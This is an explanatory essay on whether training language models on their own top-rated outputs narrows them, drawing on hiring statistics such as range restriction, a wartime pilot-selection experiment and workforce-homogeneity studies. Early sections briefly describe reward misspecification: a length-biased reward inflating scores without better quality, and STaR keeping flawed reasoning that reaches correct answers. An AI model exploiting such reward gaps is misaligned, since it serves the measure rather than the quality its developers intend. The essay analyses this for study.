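# Does repeatedly training on top-rated outputs narrow a model the way selection narrows a workforce?

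## How models are trained on their own top-rated outputs

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This pretraining produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and much of it works by selection. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, scores the answers, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the model to produce more like them. The score, or reward, can come from a person, a checking program or another model. Developers often repeat the cycle with the newly trained model.

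Employers do something similar when they test many applicants and hire the top scorers, and personnel psychologists have long studied how that affects a workforce. Two of their questions also apply to models. Does selection reduce the variety of behavior, so that a model's answers come to resemble one another? And does it make the measure used for selection look better or worse than it is? Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose a reward gives a few undeserved points for length. Training on the top-rated outputs will make answers longer and raise the average reward, perhaps without improving quality, and this could happen whether the long answers are all alike or very different. Even a flawless reward could leave a model with only one way of solving each problem.

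### Sampling and temperature

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) represents a model as a probability distribution over complete answers.

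Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. The model picks the top token 87 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 67 percent at temperature 1 and 51 percent at temperature 2. At temperature zero, it always picks the top token. The best setting depends on how many tries the model gets. When Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested one of OpenAI's early programming models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single try per problem and 0.8 for a hundred tries. The variety of a model's answers therefore depends partly on temperature, which is set separately from training, so comparisons between models need to use the same temperature or tune it fairly for each.

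### From picking the best answer to training on it

The simplest form of selection, best-of-n, does not change the model. The developer samples n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. How much this helps depends heavily on how the developer judges the answers. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7 percent of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With a hundred samples per problem, and unit tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5 percent. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent.

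Best-of-n costs n samples every time anyone asks a question. Rejection sampling fine-tuning pays that cost once, during training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, break it into three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep only those with the highest reward, which for a mathematics problem usually means the correct ones.
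3. Train the model to make the kept answers more probable.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, in this case its own top-rated outputs.

A model might solve a certain problem by algebra 60 percent of the time and by a drawing 10 percent of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. Filtering for correctness removes the errors and, in principle, keeps the six-to-one ratio of algebra to drawing. In practice, the developer samples only a handful of answers, and a set of four will include no drawing about 66 percent of the time. The training data for that problem then has no examples of the drawing method, and such losses can add up over repeated rounds.

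In iterated self-training, each round's samples come from the newly trained model. In *STaR*, an early example from March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before each answer. They trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, used the trained model to produce the next batch, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. Each round started again from the original GPT-J, so only the data carried over. Problems the model always failed produced no reasoning to train on, so the researchers showed it the correct answers to those, had it reason backwards, and removed the hint before training. The final model scored 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model thirty times the size.

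The filter in STaR checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer goes into the training data along with good reasoning. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the hints made such cases substantially more common. This is a small, early case of misspecification, a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want.

In August 2023, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues ran the cycle on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, using graded scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. In a "Grow" step, the language model translates each sentence many times. In each "Improve" step, it trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The threshold rises each time, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, leaving fewer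 but higher-scoring translations. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward went from 70.9 for ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 in a run with two Grow steps. A rise was more or less guaranteed, because the same kind of reward was used to filter the training data. Human raters also rated the translations higher than those of the supervised baseline, which is better evidence of improvement.

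Both groups worried about the model drifting too far. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training mix. Singh and colleagues followed in December 2023 with ReST-EM, which used a simple right-or-wrong reward. They dropped the human answers but went back to the base model at every round, as STaR had done. The basic recipe has since become routine. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes rejection sampling fine-tuning as widely used, with the reports on the Qwen3, Kimi and GLM-5 models among its examples, and notes that developers also use it as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

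### Reinforcement learning as a softer selection

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and training then pushes the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Both methods are closely related to training on filtered outputs. Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR approximates the policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the wrong ones drop out of the formula, so the model trains only on the right ones.

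In practice, the two families differ in how they use poor answers. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in four is right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The right answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the others. Rejection sampling would give the right answer a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses poor answers, since it trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

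Self-training and reinforcement learning also differ in the size of their steps. A self-training run typically has a few rounds, each using a large batch of samples from a frozen model. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates, drawing new samples from the updated model each time. Xiong and colleagues drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, for well over a hundred iterations. Developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started.

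Variety depends a good deal on whether training uses the poor answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split RLVR into rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, and trained models on each alone. Their analysis of the update rule shows that raising the probability of a token from a correct answer takes probability away from every other token, including those that would have led to a different correct answer. Lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer redistributes that probability among the other tokens, in proportion to what they already had. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, fit this analysis. Training on correct answers alone improved accuracy on the first try, but given more than eight tries per problem, the trained model did worse than the untrained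 one. Training on wrong answers alone improved results at every number of tries up to 256.

Other groups found an effect in the same direction. Xiong and colleagues saw the model's next-token probabilities narrow much faster under a refined version of rejection sampling than under GRPO, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the most severe narrowing when training used only tokens from answers with average or better rewards. Findings on how much this reduces accuracy are less consistent. Xiong and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, which averaged 56.1 and 56.3 percent across three mathematics benchmarks. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), rejection sampling collapsed within twenty steps on a model with half a billion parameters, while GRPO stayed stable. Model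 size may explain some of this discrepancy. Wrong answers are not always useful, either. Xiong and colleagues found that prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong did real harm under a simpler algorithm than GRPO. All of this work used small models, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a large commercial system.

### Measuring how varied the answers are

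Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or method. Researchers call a large loss of diversity "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse". They measure diversity in several ways, which do not always give consistent results.

Entropy is the sum of each option's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign flipped. Four equally likely options give an entropy of 1.39, while one option at 97 percent and three at 1 percent give 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Training papers usually report entropy for the choice of the next token, since nobody can list every possible answer. This is easy to track but a somewhat indirect measure of whether the model has narrowed, because, as Gurung and colleagues point out, independent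 samples are often surface variations on one strategy.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers, average it and subtract the average from 1. They also count distinct word sequences and, for mathematics, distinct equations.

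*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates how the average distance between answers flattens out as variety grows. If a large set of answers divides evenly among methods with nothing in common, the average distance is 0.5 for two methods, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi score instead starts from a table of the similarities between all n answers. When the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated as if they were probabilities. The score is e raised to the power of that entropy. It gives an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all are identical to n when no two have anything in common. In the example above, the scores are 2, 4 and 8. Ninety answers by one method and ten by an unrelated one score 1.38. The score doesn't measure quality, so a set of unrelated nonsense answers would score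 very high.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of variety on collections whose variety they had controlled. Average distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, and they advise against it. Graph entropy did best overall, and the Vendi score was their next choice. No measure reliably ranked the collections of real text on every aspect of variety, and switching the embedding model changed how well individual measures did. Their collections held 10,000 items each, far more than the few dozen answers in a typical study of model outputs, so the ranking may not apply exactly to such studies. Still, a small difference in average distance between two models is weak evidence even of which one's outputs are more varied.

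For mathematics and programming, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers to each problem (they used 200), counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over problems. The result equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect judge. For one of their example problems, a single sample was correct with probability 0.005, but a hundred samples would include a correct answer about 39 percent of the time.

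The ranking of two models can flip as k grows. For example, one model might solve every problem with probability 0.3, while another solves half of the problems with probability 0.8 and never solves the rest.

| Tries (k) | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

If training turned the even model into the patchy one, a leaderboard of single-try accuracy would show a gain of ten points, even though the model had lost the ability to solve half of the problems.

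However, pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. A model that gives the same correct answer in the same words every time scores a perfect 1 at every k. Random guessing also scores well when a question has few options. On a five-option test like CommonsenseQA, it gives a pass@8 of 0.83. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a split in the literature, in which work on reasoning uses pass@k to measure diversity and other work uses measures of wording or meaning. Two papers that report a loss of diversity may therefore be describing different kinds of loss.

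### Applicants, tests and job performance

In the comparison with hiring, the samples for a prompt are the applicants, the reward is the selection test (the predictor), and the outputs that pass the filter are the hires. True quality corresponds to later job performance, which personnel psychologists call the criterion. The test's validity is the correlation between predictor and criterion. An employer who checks a test only on the people hired through it sees a narrower spread of scores than the applicants had, which changes the correlation. This is called restriction of range, and a developer who inspects only top-rated outputs has much the same problem. The comparison is weakest when the process repeats. A firm that hires badly this year still draws next year's applicants from the outside world, whereas in iterated self-training the kept outputs shape the model that produces the next samples.

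## Hiring statistics: what a selected group shows about the test that selected it

Restriction of range usually makes a hiring test look less predictive than it is. The people hired have similar test scores, and small differences in score can account for only a small part of the differences in their performance, so the correlation between scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants.

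Karl Pearson worked out the size of this effect in a 1903 paper on how natural selection on one organ changes the variability of other organs and the correlations between them. Forty years later, the US Army Air Forces met the same problem with trainee pilots, and Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, set out Pearson's formulas for use in personnel testing.

### Selecting directly on the test

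Suppose an employer ranks applicants by test score and hires from the top, ignoring everything else. Let r be the test's validity among all applicants. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The validity among the people hired is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This result comes from splitting performance into two parts. Measured in units of the applicants' standard deviation, performance has a variance of 1. The part that follows from the test score has a variance of r², and the rest, which is unrelated to the score, has a variance of 1 − r². Hiring by score multiplies the first variance by u² and leaves the second unchanged, so performance among the people hired has a variance of 1 − r² + r²u². The correlation between score and performance in this group is the standard deviation of the first part, now ru,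 divided by the standard deviation of performance, √(1 − r² + r²u²).

This assumes, as Thorndike states, that average performance rises in a straight line with the score over the whole range, and that individual performance varies by the same amount around that line at every score.

If scores follow a normal distribution, hiring the top 10 percent leaves u at about 0.41. A test with a validity of 0.50 among applicants then shows a validity of only about 0.23 among the people hired. Performance itself narrows much less, with its variance falling to 79 percent of what it was. Hiring only the top 1 percent would bring that down to 77 percent, and no amount of selection could push it below 75 percent, because the other three quarters of the variance have nothing to do with the test. The outcome depends far more on how good the test is:

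| Validity among applicants | Validity among the top 10 percent | Performance variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 33% |

Selecting hard on a weak predictor therefore makes performance only slightly more uniform. The test scores become much more uniform, with their variance dropping to 17 percent of its original value in every row of the table. A trait that is independent of the score varies as much after selection as before.

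With a validity of 0.50, the top 10 percent score about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant on the test, but they perform only about 0.88 standard deviations above average. An employer who looks only at the hires can easily overestimate how good they are from their scores and underestimate how good the test is from the correlation between their scores and performance.

Selection doesn't change the slope of the line relating performance to test scores. If one applicant scores a standard deviation higher than another, the employer should expect half a standard deviation more performance, whether the two come from the whole pool or from the top tenth. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that this holds when the employer selected directly on the test, or when the test measures its trait without error. The slope can be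 hard to estimate from the hires, though, because their scores differ so little.

### Selecting on something else

Employers often try out a new test on people they hired some other way, such as by interview. If test scores correlate with interview ratings, hiring by interview also narrows the range of test scores, though less than hiring on the test would have. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction.

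Let q be the correlation between test and interview among applicants, and s the correlation between interview and performance. Let k be the share of the variance in interview scores that selection removes, which is 0.83 when the firm hires the top 10 percent. The standard deviation of the test scores shrinks by a factor of √(1 − q²k). Pearson's formula for this case, turned round so that it runs from applicants to employees, gives the test's validity among the people hired:

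r′ = (r − qsk) / √((1 − q²k)(1 − s²k))

Suppose test scores, interview ratings and job performance all correlate at 0.50 with one another. If a firm hires the top tenth by interview, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is 89 percent of its original value, but the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.50 to 0.37. It falls this far because the firm has also selected on things that the interview picks up and the test doesn't. If the interview predicted performance only through what it shares with the test, its correlation with performance would be 0.25. The test's correlation with performance would then fall only to 0.46, with the same narrowing of test scores. The spread of scores is therefore not enough to tell how far a correlation has fallen.

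Indirect selection can even make a useful test look worthless. Suppose a test correlates 0.40 with job performance and 0.70 with interview scores, and interview scores correlate 0.70 with performance. Among the top tenth of applicants by interview score, the test's correlation with performance is about zero. Applicants with low test scores got in only if they had other strengths, and those strengths offset the real weaknesses reflected in their test scores.

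### An experiment with unselected pilots

From January 1942, the US Army Air Forces chose aircrew by aptitude test, in two stages. Applicants first took a Qualifying Examination, which between 25 and 50 percent of them failed, depending on the period. Those who passed took a battery of written and apparatus tests. For each aircrew job, psychologists combined the results into a weighted score from 1 to 9, called a "stanine". By the end of 1944, the minimum stanines ruled out about 70 percent of new trainees who took the battery.

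According to *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), this made it impossible to learn how rejected applicants would have done in training. Pearson's corrections could supply an estimate, but the psychologists wanted to check the assumptions behind it, and they expected real results to convince laymen better than calculations. In May 1943 they proposed sending a large group of applicants into pilot training whatever their scores. Flanagan (1948) recalls in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* that some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might expose serious defects in a procedure that seemed to work, and others wanted to leave such research for peacetime. The Army approved the proposal that June.

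About 40 examining boards across the country recruited 1,311 men, mostly between August and October 1943. Each man had to be between 18 and 27, pass a physical examination, have no criminal record and agree to skip the college course of about five months that normally came before flight training. The boards accepted men regardless of their scores on the Qualifying Examination. The men later took the classification battery, but the Army left their stanines off their service records, so the flying schools could not know who had scored well. They trained alongside ordinary cadets, and DuBois saw no indication that the recruits knew of anything that set them apart except the missed college course.

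Only about 20 percent of the 1,311 men graduated from pilot training. Some never began it, mainly for medical or administrative reasons. Flanagan reports that 265 (23 percent) of the 1,143 men who reached preflight school graduated.

The scores predicted these results well. Of the 520 men who had failed the Qualifying Examination, 45 graduated, compared with 211 of the 751 who had passed. None of the 150 men with a pilot stanine of 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 with a stanine of 2 or 3 did. On a version of the stanine that gave credit for earlier flying experience, 98 men had an 8 or a 9, and only 15 of them dropped out because of poor flying or fear, or at their own request. DuBois puts the validity of the pilot stanine in the unscreened group at about 0.66, and the validity of the Qualifying Examination at about 0.50.

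Thorndike then asked what the Army would have found if it had trained only the men who met the standards in force at the end of the war. Those standards required passing the Qualifying Examination and reaching a pilot stanine of 7, which excluded about 87 percent of the group.

| Score | Validity, all 1,036 men | Validity, 136 fully qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
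| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

An analyst with records for only the 136 qualified men would have thought the stanine a poor predictor. The analyst would also have wrongly ranked Instrument Comprehension, one of the stanine's components, above the stanine itself. Complex Coordination, an apparatus test, would have looked useless.

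By the simple formula, keeping the top 13 percent of a normal distribution should reduce a validity of 0.64 to about 0.34, but the observed value was 0.18. With only 136 men, chance could explain much of the gap, and Thorndike warns that the exact values are unstable. The formula also doesn't account for the whole-number scores or the two hurdles the men had to pass. Because the outcome was pass or fail, the psychologists used a biserial correlation, which assumes that graduation reflects an underlying skill with a normal distribution. If that skill is normally distributed among all applicants, it can't be exactly normal in a group selected for it. The experiment is strong evidence that severe selection can hide most of a test's validity, but it is only a rough check on the formula's exact predictions.

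DuBois shows the effect of indirect selection in a milder comparison, using validities for the men who passed the Qualifying Examination. An apparatus test of rudder control correlated only 0.22 with the examination, and its validity stayed at 0.40. General Information correlated 0.63 with the examination, and its validity fell from 0.46 to 0.35. With minor exceptions, tests that correlated more strongly with the examination lost more validity.

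An officer spent about three months following up men for whom the stanine had predicted wrongly, 15 with high stanines who had failed and 16 with low stanines who had graduated. The most common explanations were motivation, emotional maturity and the quality of the instructor. The classification tests measured the first two poorly and could not measure the third. Interviews after the fact are weak evidence about causes, as DuBois acknowledges, but differences of this kind would persist in a group selected by stanine.

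Thorndike also raises a problem that no formula can correct. Estimating a test's validity among all applicants requires assuming that performance means the same thing in the selected group as it would have meant in the whole pool. Flying schools were under pressure to fail a set proportion of cadets. Thorndike suspected that as the cadets got better, the schools increasingly failed men for reasons other than flying ability. If so, part of the fall in correlation would be genuine, because selection had changed what counted as success. Employers who rely on supervisors' ratings face related problems, including bias from supervisors who helped hire the people they rate.

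### The dispute over the missing applicants

Very few employers will hire a thousand people regardless of their test scores, so the rest have to estimate how much the applicants' scores would have varied. Psychologists disagree sharply about how to do this.

For decades the standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave validities after correction for restriction of range and for unreliable performance ratings. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual range corrections had often been much too large. Their revised figures, which also draw on newer data for some methods, are mostly lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the two side by side:

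| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 summary | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers planned questions, moved to the top of the list. These rankings use averages, and validity varies a good deal between workplaces. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80 percent of validities between 0.18 and 0.66, a range far wider than the revision.

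A predictive study tests applicants and measures their performance later, while a concurrent study tests people who already work for the firm. Only predictive studies have data on the applicants, so only they can supply u directly. Researchers combining many studies typically took an average u from the few that reported it and applied it to all of them. But about 80 percent of the studies were concurrent, and their participants had usually been hired without taking the test. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction in such studies is indirect and usually small, and that a correction based on predictive studies is therefore too large.

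An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 after correction if u is 0.7, but only 0.28 if u is 0.9. When there is no sound basis for estimating u, Sackett and colleagues prefer to make no correction and accept an estimate that may be slightly low.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the claim that restriction is usually small. They argue that the test in a concurrent study could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with whatever the firm originally selected on, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also object to Sackett and colleagues' use of a method called Case IV to judge the effect on validity. Case IV assumes that the original selection affected performance only through the trait the test measures. This assumption matters because, in the interview example, a nearly full spread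 of test scores is compatible with a validity of 0.46 or of 0.37, depending on what else the interview measured.

In a companion commentary, Oh, Mendoza and Le argue that not knowing how much restriction there was is no reason to assume there was none. They would start with the spread of scores among applicants for all kinds of jobs nationwide and reduce it, because applicants for any one job are more alike. An earlier study that Sackett worked on put the difference in spread at 10 percent on average for a cognitive test. Oh and colleagues also describe how a test could correlate highly with the original basis for hiring. If a firm hires on the sum of two equally weighted, unrelated scores, each score correlates 0.71 with the sum. Hiring the top tenth on that sum would reduce u for each score to about 0.76.

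Both sides are making assumptions about people nobody tested. Sackett and colleagues assume that, in most studies, the rejected applicants would have extended the range of scores only a little, because firms hire on a mix of factors that are mostly only loosely related to the test. Their critics assume that the rejected applicants would have extended it substantially, at least for cognitive tests, where they cite average values of u in the 0.70s. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues endorse corrections wherever the necessary information exists. They accept that the conditions their critics describe would produce substantial restriction, but consider them uncommon. The disagreement is hard to settle because few of the original studies record how the firm had hired the people in them. *Response to speculations about concurrent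 validities in selection* disputes that the data are missing, arguing that many reports on current employees contain the standard deviations a correction needs.

Some newer evidence favors the lower figures, though not decisively. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compares existing customers with unrestricted applicants at two financial institutions, using the same test and performance measure. Validity did not differ significantly between the two groups, and correcting the figures for existing customers would probably have made them too high. The people studied were consumers, not employees, so the finding may not apply to hiring. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds an average correlation between cognitive ability and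 job performance of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. If u had been 0.7 in every sample, the simple formula would raise the estimate only to about 0.29, assuming a typical reliability of 0.60 for the performance ratings. Restriction of range alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the new estimates and the old figure of 0.51.

One of the more sophisticated corrections, called Case V, handles indirect selection more accurately. Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have had trouble using it because they lack the information it requires.

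### What carries over to selected outputs

A developer who trains on top-rated outputs can check the reward more easily than an employer can check a hiring test, because the rejected outputs still exist. The developer can take a random sample of everything the model produced, have people carefully judge the quality of each output, and correlate those judgments with the reward. This serves the same purpose as the pilot experiment at a small fraction of the cost. It becomes harder after several rounds of training, when the current model may no longer produce the answers that earlier rounds filtered out, but a developer who kept the original model can still sample from it.

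Suppose the reward correlates 0.50 with quality across all outputs, and the developer keeps the tenth with the highest reward. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, the variance in quality is 21 percent lower among the kept outputs than among all outputs, and the variance in reward is 83 percent lower. The training data has lost this variety, and correcting the correlation for selection does not restore it. The correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.23 because the developer measures it only on the kept outputs. The same reward would again correlate 0.50 with quality on a fresh, unfiltered sample from the original model.

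For the same reason, a reward can appear to become less accurate from one round to the next simply because each new model's outputs are more alike. A fair comparison across rounds requires testing the reward on the same set of outputs each time. But restriction of range can't explain every low correlation. If the reward showed no correlation with quality in a large sample of top-rated outputs, where the formula predicts 0.23, the straight-line assumption would probably have failed, perhaps because the reward really is less accurate near the top of its range.

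## Field studies of whether workforces grow more alike

Pearson's formulas predict how much a workforce narrows when an employer hires strictly by one score. Real employers weigh many things at once, applicants choose where to apply, and employees quit. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition theory, which holds that people apply to organizations that seem to suit them (attraction), organizations choose applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). According to the theory, the staff grow more alike in personality, values and attitudes as this cycle repeats. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, notes that Schneider expected this similarity to harm organizations by making them ingrown and resistant to change.

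Under the theory, an organization can narrow through who joins and who leaves, even if no individual changes. Most field tests have measured personality. Some compare organizations at a single moment, and others follow people over time.

### Comparing organizations with one another

The best-known test is *Personality and organizations* by Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), which analyzed the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. This personality questionnaire has four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Average scores differed between organizations by more than chance would explain, even after controlling for industry. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European replication, reports that organizations accounted for 24 percent of the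 variance, or 16 percent after controlling for industry.

Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, object that such a comparison between organizations can give a strongly positive result however varied each organization's staff are. Suppose extraversion scores average 50 in one firm and 70 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The firms clearly differ, but if the scores of each firm's applicants also had a standard deviation of 10, neither firm has narrowed.

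Arithmetic weakens this objection slightly, because the variance across all managers equals the variance between organizations' averages plus the average variance within organizations. If those averages differ at all, managers in the same organization must on average vary somewhat less than managers overall. But data from a single point in time can't show that any organization became narrower, or reveal narrowing that all organizations share. If every firm hired only outgoing managers, each would have a narrow range of extraversion, but none would look unusual compared with the others.

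The European replication suggests that differences between organizations are small. It covers 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries and divides the variance on each scale among individuals, organizations, industries and countries. Individuals account for 93 to 97 percent. Organizations account for 4.1 percent on sensing–intuition, 3.1 percent on thinking–feeling and 0.3 percent on the scale where their share is lowest. With a 4 percent share, the standard deviation among colleagues is only about 2 percent smaller than it would be if managers were assigned to organizations at random.

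Part of the gap between 4 percent and 24 percent may come from the method, because the American analysis tested all four scales together. If the scales were unrelated and organizations explained 6.6 percent of the variance on each, the usual combined measure would be about 24 percent.

*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* also reports the share of organizations in which managers' scores agreed by more than chance would explain. That share was roughly a tenth for extraversion and for judging–perceiving, 34 percent for sensing–intuition and 39 percent for thinking–feeling. These percentages don't measure how similar the managers were.

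Such shares depend heavily on group size, because a small group rarely reaches statistical significance, and the average organization contributed only 17 managers. Group size probably explains why 56 to 68 percent of countries passed the same test, even though countries accounted for at most 3.5 percent of the variance on any scale. The benchmark was also lenient, because "chance" meant scores spread evenly over the whole scale. Real scores bunch in the middle, so a large enough group of managers picked at random would probably pass.

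Two earlier studies that the replication reviews found larger personality differences between occupations or jobs than between organizations, so the kind of work seems to matter more than the employer.

### Separating attraction, selection and attrition

Oh and colleagues addressed their own objection by following people over time. They collected personality data in several waves at three South Korean companies, which were in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, according to the Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* They measured the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood).

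Employees within the companies grew more alike, and selection contributed more to this than attraction or attrition. Attraction contributed most to the differences between companies. Employees grew most alike in extraversion, while the differences between companies grew most in neuroticism.

Attraction and selection can have these separate effects because a group's average can shift without its spread shrinking. A bank might attract people who are calmer than most but just as varied among themselves. If its interviewers then turn away the most reserved candidates, they narrow the range of extraversion. The Korean results are the most direct evidence that selection itself narrows a workforce, but they come from only three companies in one country. Selection could also have the largest effect of the three processes and still have a small one.

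Other research only weakly supports the idea that people seek out employers who resemble them. In *Do People Make the Place?*, a laboratory study, participants received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. Those who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of potential colleagues, senior managers and people looking for similar work. Once Billsberry controlled for the type of work, no significant effect remained, which suggests that the applicants were choosing a line of work rather than a particular company.

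### Do the misfits leave?

Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found no sign that one company's workforce grew more alike in personality as people left. They used the records of 529 managers, professionals and technical staff whom a multinational oil company hired between 1964 and 1966 and tested on ten personality traits within their first two years. Over the next fifteen years, 355 of them left, mostly by choice. Those who stayed did not differ significantly from those who left on any trait, either in average score or in how much scores varied.

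Bretz and Dreher argue that their sample was large enough to detect almost any narrowing. But their calculation applies to differences in averages, and differences in spread are harder to detect. If the scores were roughly normal, the standard deviations of the 174 stayers and the 355 leavers would have had to differ by about 13 percent for the difference to be statistically significant. The result therefore rules out a large effect of attrition on these traits, but not a narrowing of a few percent.

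Billsberry's review includes evidence on both sides. Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers (1991) studied 344 managers in four British organizations and expected senior managers to be closer to their organization's typical personality because they had lasted longer. They were no closer than the other managers. Jackson and colleagues (1991) studied 939 executives in the top management teams of 93 American banks and financial holding companies, and found that executives who differed more from their teammates were more likely to leave. However, the study compared age, education and career history, and differences in these may affect people's careers for reasons unrelated to personality.

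Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, compared newer and longer-serving managers at a chain of bookshops, all 87 of them women. The variance in judging–perceiving was 884 among managers with less than a year and a half of service and 432 among those with more than five years. The variance in extraversion was 499 in the newer group and 808 in the longer-serving group. Neither difference was statistically significant in so small a sample. When Denton compared 15 sales districts, those with longer-serving managers varied significantly less on judging–perceiving and significantly more on extraversion. Denton suggests that extraversion may matter little to success in running a bookshop, which would leave it free to vary.

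### German careers from 2005 to 2017

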